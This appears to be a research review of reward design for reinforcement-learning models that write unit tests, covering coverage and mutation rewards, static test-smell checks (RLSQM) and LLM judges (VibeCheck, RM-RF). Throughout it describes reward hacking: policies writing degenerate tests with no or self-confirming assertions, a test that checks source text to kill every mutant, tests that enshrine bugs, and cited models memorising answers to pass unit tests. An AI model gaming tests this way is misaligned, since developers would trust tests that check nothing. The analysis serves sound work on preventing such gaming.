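# Static checks, test-smell penalties and LLM judges as rewards for training models to write tests

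## How test writers are rewarded, and what a degenerate test is

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program, usually a single function, on chosen inputs and checks the result. Developers write unit tests to catch faults early and to notice when a later change breaks working code. Writing them is slow and many developers avoid it, so it is an obvious task for large language models (LLMs). Researchers have begun to train models for it by reinforcement learning. The model writes tests, a machine runs and scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring tests more likely.

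The two usual scores for tests are code coverage (how much of the program the tests execute) and mutation score (how many small deliberate faults they catch), but a model can raise either one with tests that check little or nothing. To fix this, researchers have proposed inspecting the test's source code, having another language model judge the test, or changing what the score counts. It is still unclear which of these works, partly because few people have run the direct experiment on a model that writes tests.

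### Assertions, oracles and mutants

The function that a test checks is its *focal method*. A test calls the focal method and then makes one or more *assertions*, statements that fail the test if a stated condition is false. In the Python assertion `assert add(1, 1) == 2`, the 2 is the *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is right.

Most of the difficulty is in the oracle. In *PyTester* (2024), Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write tests for a function that flips signs in a list of numbers a fixed number of times to make the sum as large as possible. One test used a valid input, the list −2, 9, −8, 8, 7 with three flips, but asserted that the answer was 32 when it is 30. The test looks fine, so to find the mistake someone has to run it against a correct implementation or do the sum by hand.

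*Coverage* is the share of the code's lines or branches that a test suite executes, where a branch is one of the possible paths out of a decision such as an "if". It takes little compute to measure, but a line counts as covered once it runs, even if no assertion checks the result.

Mutation testing asks for more. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change: a plus becomes a minus, `<` becomes `<=`, a constant goes up by one. Each copy is a *mutant*. A test *kills* a mutant by passing on the original and failing on the copy, and the *mutation score* of a suite is

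mutation score = (mutants that at least one test in the suite kills) ÷ (all mutants).

Long tests don't necessarily score well. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that decides whether rotating a list can sort it by trying a shift of one place, then two, and so on. The paper's mutant starts at two. CodeRM-8B, a model built to write tests in quantity, produced lists that were already sorted or needed a shift of two, and the mutant got all of those right. The list [2, 1] needs a shift of exactly one, so it kills the mutant.

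### From a score to a training signal

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than fifty papers on reinforcement learning for code and sorts the rewards by source: tools that compile, run or analyse the output, comparison with a reference answer, and learned evaluators. Coverage and mutation score belong to the first group. Both are *execution rewards*, since the trainer has to run the tests to compute them.

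PyTester shows a complete loop. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started from CodeT5-large, a small language model for code, and first fine-tuned it to reproduce existing tests from a description of the function. That kind of training has a limit, they argue, because it teaches the model to match the reference tests exactly when plenty of other tests would do as well. So they went on to reinforcement learning, where the model being trained (the *policy*) writes a test and a program awards points as follows:

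- a test that parses as valid Python earns points, and one that does not parse loses points;
- a test that parses, runs and passes all its assertions on a reference solution earns more, plus an amount that rises with coverage;
- a test that crashes, or that fails an assertion, loses points.

The reward is the total minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The oracle is the reference solution, which is assumed to be correct during training. An assertion counts as right if it agrees with that solution.

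The points still have to change the model, and PyTester uses *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) for that. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built it to keep each update small. The algorithm works with an output's advantage A, which is how much better the output scored than expected, and with a ratio r, the output's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. It then maximises

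min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a test did better than expected. Raising that test's probability improves the objective until the probability has gone up by a fifth, and beyond that point there is nothing more to gain from it in that update.

PPO needs a second trained model, the critic, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which doesn't need a critic. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward (many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others". Newer work on test writing mostly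 uses GRPO. Only reward differences within a group affect the advantages, which is important for the discussion below.

### One function, six tests

Take a shop that charges 5 for delivery and nothing on orders of 50 or more.

```
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The table shows how six tests score against five mutants. One mutant changes `>=` to `>`, another changes `>=` to `<`, and the other three change 50 to 51, 0 to 1, and 5 to 6.

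*Constructed for illustration: six tests of `shipping`.*

| Test | What the test does | Coverage | Mutants killed | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calls the function with 60 and with 10; asserts nothing | 100% | none | 0 of 5 |
| B | Asserts that each of those results is not `None` | 100% | none | 0 of 5 |
| C | Asserts that each result equals itself: `shipping(60) == shipping(60)`, and the same for 10 | 100% | none | 0 of 5 |
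| D | Asserts 0 for 60 and 5 for 10 | 100% | `<`; 0 to 1; 5 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| E | As D, and asserts 0 for 50 | 100% | all five | 5 of 5 |
| F | Makes both calls; asserts only that the function's source text is unchanged | 100% | all five | 5 of 5 |

D misses two mutants, `>=` changed to `>` and 50 changed to 51, because they alter the result only for totals at or just above 50. E tests a total in that range, and D does not.

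A *degenerate test* earns reward but can reveal few or no faults in behaviour. If the reward is coverage, A, B, C and F are degenerate. The first three can catch a few faults. A would fail if the function crashed, B would also fail if somebody forgot the `return`, and C would catch a function that answered at random. None of them would detect a customer paying the wrong fee. D is a genuine test, but it needs one more input.

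A policy that learns to write degenerate tests because they score well is *reward hacking*: raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. Researchers on code models mostly use the term for cases where the model writes the program and tests grade it. Under a definition in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a program hacks the reward if it gets a passing score without being a correct, general solution. Detecting the test's input and returning a memorised answer is a typical case. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites several studies in which models exploited unit-test rewards that lacked safeguards. When the model writes the tests instead, the tests themselves have to be graded, and they are then used to grade programs. Zhu and colleagues, for example,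 used test suites to pick the best of ten candidate programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Random picking got about 22.5% right, and picking with their trained model's tests got 48.78%. A suite made of test A would have passed every candidate that didn't crash, leaving the choice close to random.

### What coverage pays for

Coverage gives A the same score as E. If the six tests form one GRPO group with coverage as the reward, every test scores 1, the average is 1, and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains, for models that prove theorems, that the reward contributes no gradient when all the samples in a group succeed or all fail. So a coverage reward can train a policy to write tests that run and reach every branch, but once they do, it cannot move the policy from A to E.

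PyTester rewards coverage only when every assertion passes. This keeps out wrong oracles, but it can also push a policy away from asserting an expected value it isn't certain of. Suppose a passing test with full coverage earns R points, a failed assertion loses p points, and the policy guesses the value correctly with probability q. A test that asserts its guess then earns qR − (1−q)p on average. Test B earns R every time, so it has the higher expected reward for any q below 1.

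That conclusion comes from the reward rule alone, and the trained model did not go that way, or not far. Of the outputs from PyTester, 84% passed on the reference solution, with 80% coverage and a mutation score of 61%, although the reward did not include mutation score. A model that mostly wrote tests like B and C would have scored near zero on mutants. PyTester was also still asserting particular values, since 10.75% of its test cases failed on a wrong assertion. The set-up probably helped, because the fine-tuning examples were ordinary assertions about expected values, the drift penalty kept the policy near them, and each prompt ended in the word `assert`, which makes test A hard to write. Longer training or a weaker drift penalty might have led to a different result.

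In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) gave coverage no weight in their reward for test writers because, they argue, rewarding it encourages assertions like `f(x) is not None`, which is test B. By their account, other systems still reward coverage. TestCTRL optimises a learned coverage reward, and TestDecision rewards the coverage that each new test adds.

### What a mutation score pays for

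With the mutation score as the reward, the same six tests score 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 1 and 1, for an average of about 0.43. A, B and C get an advantage of −0.43, D gets +0.17, and E gets +0.57. Training now pushes the model away from the empty tests and towards the one that checks the boundary, as it should. Huang and colleagues also cite studies that found that mutation score tracks the detection of real faults more closely than coverage does.

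F gets +0.57 too.

Every mutant is an edit to the source, so a test like F, which compares the source with a stored copy, fails on every mutant, provided the mutation tool puts the changed code where the test can read it. F contains no information about delivery fees. If the programmer had typed `>` by mistake, F would have stored the mistake and passed. F also fails if the variable `total` is renamed to `amount`, which changes nothing for the customer. F can even score higher than every test that checks behaviour. If the shop's totals are whole numbers, a mutant that reads `total > 49` behaves exactly like the original. F kills this *equivalent mutant*, which no check on behaviour can do.

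Rewards in use are rarely the mutation score alone, and the added terms can once again reward empty tests. The quality score of Huang and colleagues is 0.2 times the share of tests that pass on the reference code plus 0.8 times the mutation score. By that formula, A, B and C would each earn 0.2 just for passing, while a test with a wrong expected value earns nothing. If a function is so hard that seven of the eight suites in a group assert wrong values in every test, and the eighth asserts nothing, the average reward is 0.025, the empty suite has an advantage of +0.175, and training reinforces it. This example does not show how often that happens in practice, and on functions the policy can handle, suites with correct assertions easily outscore empty ones.

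Mutation score also doesn't penalize redundant tests. E plus ten copies of E still kills five mutants out of five, so the policy loses no reward by repeating tests. Zhu and colleagues include a penalty for tests that kill no new mutants. When they trained a version without it, its suites on HumanEval+ averaged 14.20 tests, compared with 6.14 for the full version, and its mutation score stayed high. Huang and colleagues report a similar increase on one benchmark under their plain quality score, from 2.53 tests per suite before training to 3.43 after, but this is weaker evidence. They counted only the first five tests of each suite, and the untrained model was already writing a dozen or more, so some of the increase may just reflect more suites that ran at all. On their other four benchmarks, the count stayed level or fell slightly.

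The last problem concerns the oracle, because the reward can favour a test that records a bug as correct behaviour. Suppose the shop's rule is free delivery from 50 upwards, but the code has the bug `total > 50`. A good tester asserts that `shipping(50)` is 0. That assertion fails on the buggy code, so it can't kill any mutants, and in most of these schemes it lowers the policy's reward. The wrong assertion, that `shipping(50)` is 5, passes. It also kills the mutant that changes `>` to `>=`, which is the correct program. If we make the matching five changes to the buggy code, D kills three of the mutants, and D with the wrong assertion added kills four, so the reward goes up.

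How much this matters depends on the reference code. PyTester was trained on programming exercises whose solutions were known to pass their own tests, so it is fairly safe to assume they are correct. Huang and colleagues trained on about 10,500 Python functions from public repositories and used each function as its own reference, so any bugs in those functions became part of the oracle. Tests that record current behaviour can help a developer notice when a later edit changes it, but they can't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

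Researchers have proposed three remedies. The first rewards the visible form of a good test. It uses *static checks*, which read the source without running it, to confirm that an assertion is present and that *test smells*, patterns that testers regard as bad practice, are absent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues train a test writer on static quality metrics and call the method RLSQM. The second uses an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the test. *RM-RF* (2026), for instance, presents a reward model that evaluates unit tests without running them. The third still runs the tests but changes what earns the reward. Zhu and colleagues reward a test only for killing mutants that no earlier test has killed, and *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* trains the test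 writer against a model that writes code. Supporters of these remedies disagree about whether static checks pick out useful tests or only tidy ones, whether a judge's scores still track quality after a policy has trained against them, and whether a policy's ability to game the combined signals depends on whether they are added up or one is made a condition for the rest.

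## The case for static checks: rewarding assertions and penalising test smells

In the shipping example, test A earns full coverage without asserting anything, but a ten-line program could flag it by searching its source for an assertion. Suppose the trainer adds one point to the coverage reward for any test that contains one. A then earns 1 and the other five tests earn 2, the group average is about 1.83, and A's advantage falls from zero to −0.83. Training now moves the policy away from A. (B and C contain assertions as well, so they collect the point too.)

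A static check also takes little compute, because it needs only a parser. Before a test can run for an execution reward, the trainer usually has to build the project around it. This is easy for stand-alone exercises like the ones PyTester trained on, but harder for real repositories. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of 95 sources by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), points out that a test there depends on surrounding types, imports, initialisation and the project's own test conventions. A mutation score takes even more compute, because the trainer repeats the run for every mutant. The work of compiling and running each candidate also motivated the learned reward model in *RM-RF*. Steenhoek and colleagues used static checks to score more than six million generated tests without compiling any of them.

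Static checks are also deterministic. A rule like "contains an assertion" always gives the same result for the same text, and a developer who disagrees with the result can look up the rule. An execution reward changes between runs when a test is "flaky", passing on one run and failing on the next because it depends on timing or random numbers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) cites earlier work that found flaky tests among those written by LLMs.

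Another advantage of static checks is that they don't use the reference code, so they give no extra reward to an assertion that records one of its bugs. An execution reward can favour such an assertion, as with the shop whose code has `total > 50` by mistake. A static check gives the same reward whether the expected value is right or wrong, so it also doesn't help the policy find the right value.

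Finally, someone has to read and maintain these tests, and neither coverage nor mutation score measures how hard that is. The amount of machine-written test code is growing. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* reports that coding agents (LLM-based programs that work largely on their own) made 7% of all commits containing tests in its dataset, and 17% in repositories created in 2025. Agents added mocks, which stand in for real dependencies such as a database, in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% of other test commits. A test with too many mocks may mostly check the mocks themselves. A static check could count mocks because they are visible in the source.

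### Test smells and the tools that find them

Developers had lists of bad habits in test code long before LLMs wrote any. Van Deursen and colleagues published the first catalogue of test smells in 2001, with 11 smells and a way to repair each. Silva, Bezerra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Test Smells Across Programming Languages*, reviewed 117 papers and counted 213 smells, 176 of which appear in the literature for only one language or test framework. The following ones matter here:

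- *Unknown Test*: the test has no assertion. This smell turned up in more combinations of language and framework than any other.
- *Conditional Test Logic*: the test contains an "if" or a loop, so a reader can't easily tell which assertions will run.
- *Duplicate Assert*: the test repeats an assertion.
- *Assertion Roulette*: the test has several assertions without explanatory messages, so a developer has to work out which one failed.
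- *Magic Number*: an assertion contains a bare number with no explanation.
- *Sleepy Test*: the test pauses for a fixed time and hopes that some other process has finished.
- *Mystery Guest*: the test depends on something outside itself, such as a file.

Most detectors apply hand-written rules. The widely used Java tool tsDetect parses the test into an abstract syntax tree, in which each statement and expression is a node, and looks for patterns in the tree. For example, it detects Assertion Roulette by looking for several assertions that lack a message. It covers 19 smells, and a similar tool, JNose, covers 21. Other detectors compare measurements of the code with thresholds, apply machine learning to its text, or monitor the test as it runs (which is not a static check). Silva and colleagues found 36 tools for detecting or repairing smells, but only 22 are still available, 15 of them for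 Java.

Test smells are warnings about quality, but a smelly test can still work. A trainer who wants to penalise smells has to decide which ones, and researchers disagree about which are harmful. Silva and colleagues found that Eager Test, where a single test exercises several methods, was rated "highly harmful" in one study and "not harmful" in another. Researchers agree more that Sleepy Test, Mystery Guest and a few others make tests hard to maintain.

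Test E, the best test of `shipping`, has both Assertion Roulette and Magic Number, because its three assertions have no messages and use bare numbers. Penalising Assertion Roulette during training would favour a version of E with fewer assertions. The model could produce that version by dropping the check at 50, the only one that catches the boundary mutants.

### How RLSQM trains a test writer

The main experiment on static rewards is *Reinforcement Learning from Static Quality Metrics* (RLSQM), which Steenhoek and colleagues first posted in 2023. They tried this approach because language models learn to write tests from public code, which contains many bad tests. They cite Bavota and colleagues, who found that test code with smells is harder to understand and maintain, and Spadini and colleagues, who linked smells to production code that changes more often and has more defects. The second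 finding is a correlation, and difficult code could well cause both the smells and the defects.

They started from 100 C# projects on GitHub with at least five stars and kept the 82 that used MSTest, a Microsoft test framework. These gave 62,103 focal methods, which averaged 6.5 lines of code and 1.6 parameters. For each method, OpenAI's Codex (version code-cushman-001) wrote 100 tests. The prompt contained the focal method with as much of its surrounding file as would fit, then the path of an imaginary test file and the opening line of a test, which Codex completed.

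A program called the Quality Analyzer then scored every test. It works much like tsDetect, parsing the C# code and walking through the syntax tree, and it checks whether the test:

- is syntactically correct;
- contains at least one assertion;
- calls the focal method;
- contains a comment;
- has a descriptive name, such as `TestAdd_EmptyString_ReturnsZero` instead of `TestAdd`;
- repeats an identical assertion on consecutive lines;
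- contains conditional logic or exception handling.

The last two are smells, and the rest are things a good test should have.

In the first of three training stages, the researchers used the analyser to select tests that parsed, contained an assertion, called the focal method and had neither of the two smells. They then fine-tuned Codex on those tests. This stage needs no human labels, but the model sees only good examples, so it isn't directly taught to avoid bad tests. The stage was still necessary because applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model was unstable and sometimes resulted in empty tests.

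The second stage built a reward model. The researchers took a copy of the fine-tuned model, replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number, and trained it on 10,000 tests to predict the analyser's score. With the *individual reward*, which targets one property at a time, that score is

- −1 if the test has a syntax error;
- 0 if it parses but lacks the desired property;
- 1 if it parses and has the property.

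For a smell, the desired property is its absence. Without the −1, a test that doesn't parse would score the same as a valid test that lacks an assertion.

Steenhoek and colleagues trained a model to copy the analyser, which is itself fast and exact. They acknowledge that the analyser could have supplied the reward directly, but they preferred a model because it can also learn vaguer qualities, including human ratings, and can estimate a score for code that the analyser fails to parse. The copy had almost no error on held-out data. Still, the policy trains against a prediction of the rule instead of the rule itself, which gives up part of the appeal of static checks, and anyone repeating the experiment could use the analyser directly.

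In the third stage, PPO trained the policy on 1,000 prompts. The reward was

reward = predicted score − 0.02 × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model. PyTester has a drift penalty of the same kind. This one is mild. Gaining the property is worth one point, so the penalty cancels the gain only when KL reaches 50. If the trainer computes KL in the usual way, by adding up the log-ratios of the token probabilities, then in a test of 100 tokens each token would have to become about 1.6 times as likely as before, on average, to reach that level.

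The procedure took fairly little compute. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, fine-tuning took about 16 hours, training the reward model 2.5 hours and PPO 4 hours.

### Which properties to reward

The researchers chose their targets after looking at what Codex wrote before any training.

*Properties of the tests written by base Codex, and the targets chosen by Steenhoek and colleagues.*

| Property | Share of tests | Target? |
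|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax | 83.49% | Part of every reward |
| Contains an assertion | 69.18% | Yes |
| Calls the focal method | 63.44% | Yes |
| Contains a comment | 20.71% | Yes |
| Descriptive name | 12.70% | Yes |
| Conditional logic or exception handling | 2.31% | Yes |
| Duplicate assertion | 2.26% | Yes |
| Assertion Roulette | 18.11% | No, minor to developers |
| Magic Number | 17.78% | No, minor to developers |
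| Sensitive Equality | 2.65% | No, minor to developers |
| Redundant Print | 1.40% | No, rare |
| Sleepy Test | 0.60% | No, rare |
| Empty Test | 0.34% | No, rare |
| Mystery Guest | 0.24% | No, rare |
| Resource Optimism | 0.01% | No, rare |

About 31% of the tests had no assertion, and about 37% never called the method they were supposed to check. (One passage of the paper swaps the two figures, but the table and the introduction both give them as stated here.) Missing assertions don't seem to be specific to C#, since Siddiq and colleagues had found that Codex left them out of 21.2% of tests on a set of Java projects.

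The two most common smells, Assertion Roulette and Magic Number, are not among the targets because developers don't mind them much. In an earlier survey, 19.4% of responses said conditional logic had a very high impact on maintainability, compared with 5.0% for Magic Number and 2.1% for Assertion Roulette. Silva and colleagues later found similarly low ratings for Magic Number in other studies. Sensitive Equality, where a test compares objects by their text representation, is not a target either, because developers had tended to dismiss warnings about it and tools can repair it automatically.

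Steenhoek and colleagues considered the remaining smells too rare to be good targets. A penalty for Sleepy Test would have given the same score to 994 of every 1,000 tests, leaving the policy very little to learn from. But Silva and colleagues list several of these rare smells, including Sleepy Test, Mystery Guest and Resource Optimism (assuming that an outside resource exists), among the most damaging to maintainability. The targets therefore reflect which smells were common enough to train on as well as which ones developers care about, and the list could be quite different for another model.

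### What the rewards achieved

The researchers evaluated the trained models on methods from projects held out of training. With individual rewards, up to 92.8% of tests contained an assertion and up to 90.9% called the focal method. Conditional logic and exception handling fell to 0.16% of tests. Every model trained with RLSQM produced valid syntax at least 97% of the time.

The gain in assertions is a little smaller than a comparison with the table suggests, because base Codex did better on the held-out methods than on the full set. The best model overall, trained with a combined reward for calling the focal method and avoiding conditionals and exceptions, included an assertion in 96.5% of its tests. Steenhoek and colleagues report this as a gain of 23.2 points, which puts the base model at about 73%.

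Much of that gain came before reinforcement learning began. The best model was at most 11.6 points ahead of the fine-tuned model on any of the syntax, best-practice and smell measures. If reinforcement learning added no more than 11.6 of the 23.2 points, fine-tuning on filtered tests supplied at least half. This still supports static checks, because the tests were filtered with the analyser. It suggests the checks are useful for cleaning training data, where no policy is rewarded for getting past them.

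Penalising test smells could improve only a few tests, because each of the two targeted smells appeared in under 3% of the base model's tests. Nearly all the visible improvement in RLSQM comes from rewarding things that good tests contain.

A reward can increase a property other than the one it targets. The policy trained to call the focal method wrote assertions more often than the policy trained to write assertions, which was a welcome side effect in this case. In the training data, 34% of calls to the focal method are inside an assertion, as in `Assert.AreEqual(3, Add(1, 2))`, and Steenhoek and colleagues suspect that their reward model learned to reward the two together.

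They also compared their best model with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which they prompted in plain English to write one test per method. RLSQM produced valid syntax in 99.6% of cases, compared with at most 90% for GPT-4, and did better on assertions, focal calls and both smells. GPT-4 more often included comments (78% of its tests) and descriptive names (23%). The first version of the paper claimed that RLSQM led on four of the seven properties, and the revised version claims five. A separate December 2024 record of the paper has the revised text and no new experiments.

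The fine-tuned models documented their tests less than base Codex did because the researchers had dropped the documentation requirements from the filter. Including those requirements made the fine-tuning set 50 times smaller, since few Codex tests had a comment, a descriptive name and all the other good properties at once. A model trained on that smaller set improved on documentation but got worse on everything else.

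The comparison shows that a small model trained on a house style can follow it better than a large model that isn't told about it. The RLSQM model was trained on the properties being scored, while GPT-4's short prompt mentioned none of them. The experiment did not measure which model's tests catch more bugs.

### What RLSQM left open, and what came next

Steenhoek and colleagues designed RLSQM to produce tests that developers could read and maintain, an aim they describe as orthogonal to raising coverage or exposing bugs. RLSQM had no execution reward and was not meant to repair a coverage or mutation reward. Their results are direct evidence that training a model with reinforcement learning can change the visible form of the tests it writes. They did not test whether an assertion check would stop a policy from gaming coverage.

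They also never compiled or ran the tests, so we don't know how many of the improved tests would compile, pass or kill a mutant. A C# test can have perfect syntax and still call a method that doesn't exist, or compile and then fail because it expects the wrong value. The researchers left compilation, passing rates and coverage to other work. Liang and colleagues' survey similarly separates constructing a test, which RLSQM worked on, from producing evidence that the test's expected behaviour is right.

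Codex and that version of GPT-4 are old models, so the base rates are weak evidence of how often a current model omits assertions. The problem may persist, since *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* still cites smells and missing assertions as known faults of LLM-written tests. But most later work on training models to write tests uses execution as the reward instead. Masud and colleagues advise making it the main reward for test generation and refining it with learned preferences. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) treats reinforcement learning on static metrics as earlier work, and its own experiments reward tests using a fixed bank of wrong programs. Huang and colleagues' quality score gives no points for a test's form.

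Static scoring survives in a smaller role in the reward of Zhu and colleagues. When a test passes on the original program and kills at least one new mutant, it earns

α × (assertion quality) + β × (value of the newly killed mutants),

where α and β are fixed weights. The assertion-quality score comes from simple rules that favour specific checks, such as strict equality or an expected exception, over a generic true-or-false assertion. It also has a cap, so that the policy can't keep raising it by piling up assertions. A test that kills nothing new gets no quality points, however well written it is, so test A would earn nothing from the static part. Their main results are for the complete reward, so they don't show how much the assertion score contributes.

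## The case for a model that judges test quality

Test C, which compares `shipping(60)` with itself, would do well on the static checks in RLSQM. It parses, contains assertions, calls the focal method and has no loops or repeated lines. Its assertions also use strict equality, which the scoring rules of Zhu and colleagues favour. But a programmer who reads it can tell that the two sides will match whatever the function returns. An LLM judge is meant to automate that reading for every test the policy writes.

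A judge could catch the other degenerate tests in the same way. B only asserts that a delivery fee isn't `None`, so an obviously wrong fee of 500 would pass. F visibly checks the source text instead of any fee. A trainer could write a static rule for each trick, but the policy could then save C's two results in variables before comparing them, or read the source text another way, and each variation would need a new rule. A judge answers a question such as "would this assertion fail if the function returned the wrong fee?", which also covers variations that nobody has listed.

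*VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a student project, in which a coding tool wrote a test to check that approving a missing item raises an error. The test calls the function inside a `try` block, and its only assertion is in the `catch` block, so if the function raises no error, no assertion runs and the test passes. LLM reviewers marked the assertion as weak. The RLSQM analyser would have penalised this test too, because it penalises all exception handling, but it would give the same penalty to a sound test that used `try` and `catch`.

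The judge can also read the specification, which would help it catch tests that record a bug, like the assertion that `shipping(50)` is 5. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that execution-based evaluation rewards such tests, and cites a finding by Konstantinou and colleagues that LLM-written oracles tend to capture what a program does instead of what it should do. A judge given the rule "free delivery from 50 upwards" could mark the 5 as wrong. This only works if the rule is written down, and for many functions the only specification is a short comment.

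### Rubrics, comparisons and reward models

The simplest judge is a general-purpose LLM with a prompt. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt usually contains the rubric and asks for either a number or a yes-or-no verdict. VibeCheck's prompt asks for a score from 0 to 5 on each of these:

- whether the tests will run;
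- whether the assertions check real behaviour or are superficial;
- how well the tests cover the logic and edge cases;
- whether the tests are isolated from databases, networks, clocks and randomness;
- how readable and maintainable they are.

The judge also has to list weak assertions, missing cases and anything that would stop the tests from running. Tabassum and colleagues used the prompt on tests for 15 student projects. Three AI coding tools and a plain version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind all three, wrote the tests and then reviewed each other's work. The reviewers reported weak assertions in 62% of the test files from Kiro, the best of the tools, and in 93% of those from Cursor. No human checked these judgments, and since all four reviewers ran on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

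The scores were much more favorable than the lists of problems. Kiro averaged 4.37 out of 5 for assertion strength, although the reviewers found weak assertions in most of its files. It averaged 4.52 for covering edge cases, although they found missing cases in 83% of the files. This would be a problem in training, because GRPO learns from differences in reward, and a judge that gives nearly every test a 4 or a 5 produces few of them. Counting the listed problems might distinguish between tests better than asking for a score, but VibeCheck didn't try this as a reward.

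A more specific rubric might also help. Before looking at any generated tests, Tabassum and colleagues wrote a checklist for each project, listing the behaviours that a good suite should test. A suite gets credit for a behaviour only if some test exercises it with a meaningful assertion, so checking for a non-null result doesn't count. A checklist for `shipping` might have three entries: orders under 50 pay 5, orders over 50 pay nothing, and an order of exactly 50 pays nothing. B would get no credit, D would get two out of three and E all three. A judge asked only about assertion strength in general could easily give D and E the same score. The drawback is that a person or another model has to write a checklist for every function.

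A judge can also be shown two tests and asked which is better. In *CPP-UT-Bench* (2024), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of generated C++ tests and picked the one closer to a reference test. If this comparison were used as a reward, a good test could lose because it differs from the reference. PyTester's designers saw the same weakness in fine-tuning.

Asking a judge to compare two answers directly avoids ties. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), ten models scored programs, rather than tests, one at a time from 1 to 5. A correct program and an incorrect one got the same score about half the time. In head-to-head comparisons, though, swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14%. A trainer can ask twice, once in each order, but a GRPO group of eight tests contains 28 pairs, so this takes 56 calls for one prompt.

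The remaining option is a trained reward model, which learns to score tests from labelled examples. The labels can come from the static analyser, as they did for RLSQM's reward model, or from running the tests, as in *RM-RF*.

### RM-RF: predicting the result of a run

RM-RF is a language model that reads the source file, the existing test file and one proposed new test, and predicts whether the enlarged suite will compile and run, whether coverage will go up and whether the mutation kill rate will go up. The last two depend on what the suite already contains, so a test that raises both when added to an empty suite raises neither when added a second time.

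The researchers collected 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go from public GitHub projects. About half were working tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model. Most of the rest were human-written tests, either intact or broken by LLMs instructed to introduce syntax errors, invalid calls or missing checks. The labels came from standard tools for each language, which ran the tests and measured coverage and how many mutants the tests killed. No project appeared in both the training and validation sets.

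They fine-tuned four models with 1.5 to 22 billion parameters. The best was the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which beat larger models that had received lighter fine-tuning. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine precision (how often a predicted label is right) and recall (what share of true cases the model finds) on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three columns are for a holdout set of tests written by newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1.

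*F1 scores of the best RM-RF model, trained on yes-or-no labels.*

| Prediction | Validation, before fine-tuning | Validation, after | Holdout, Go | Holdout, Java | Holdout, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suite runs | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Coverage goes up | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Mutation kill rate goes up | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Fine-tuning helped, but much of the improvement disappeared on tests from other models. A version that learned to predict the size of each gain scored higher in eight of the nine holdout cells. RM-RF often missed absent dependencies and duplicate definitions, but was better at detecting invalid calls and undefined names.

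These scores are low for something meant to replace execution, but RM-RF is much faster. The 22-billion-parameter version scored every sample in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days. A noisy reward can still be useful if its errors are random. Suppose a judge labels 63% of tests correctly, and a group contains one test that raises the kill rate and one that doesn't. The judge ranks them correctly about 40% of the time, gives them the same label 47% of the time and reverses them 14% of the time. Averaged over thousands of prompts, the reward still favours the better test.

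But some of RM-RF's errors are systematic. The researchers call a new test useful if it runs and raises either coverage or the kill rate. For each of six models, they ran the tests to measure the share that were useful, then compared it with the share RM-RF predicted. For GPT-5, the overall shares are close, at 36% measured and 33% predicted. But RM-RF predicted 41% for Go, where the measured share was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%. These two errors largely cancel in the total. The errors don't cancel for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where RM-RF predicted 27% overall and the measured share was 8%.

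The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and measured quality as evidence that RM-RF ranks test cases well. But ranking only the six models by their published shares gives similar correlations, so the figure may reflect how well RM-RF ranks models, which is much easier than ranking tests within a group.

Making RM-RF more accurate wouldn't solve the problem of degenerate tests, because it predicts execution signals and so misses whatever they miss. A perfect version would rate test A as a useful addition to an empty suite, because A raises coverage. It would also rate F and the assertion that records the shop's bug as useful, because they kill mutants. It's unclear how much these signals miss in machine-written tests, since *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found few studies that examine this. RM-RF makes an execution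 reward faster to compute, which is useful on projects that take a long time to build, but it doesn't check whether a test makes sense, which is what a judge was supposed to add.

### Checking the expected value

The specification helps only if the judge can work out the right answer. CodeJudgeBench tests this on 840 pairs of unit tests. The judge gets the text of a programming-competition problem and two tests, each with an input and an expected output, and must pick the correct expected output without seeing or running any code. Jiang and colleagues presented every pair twice, in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

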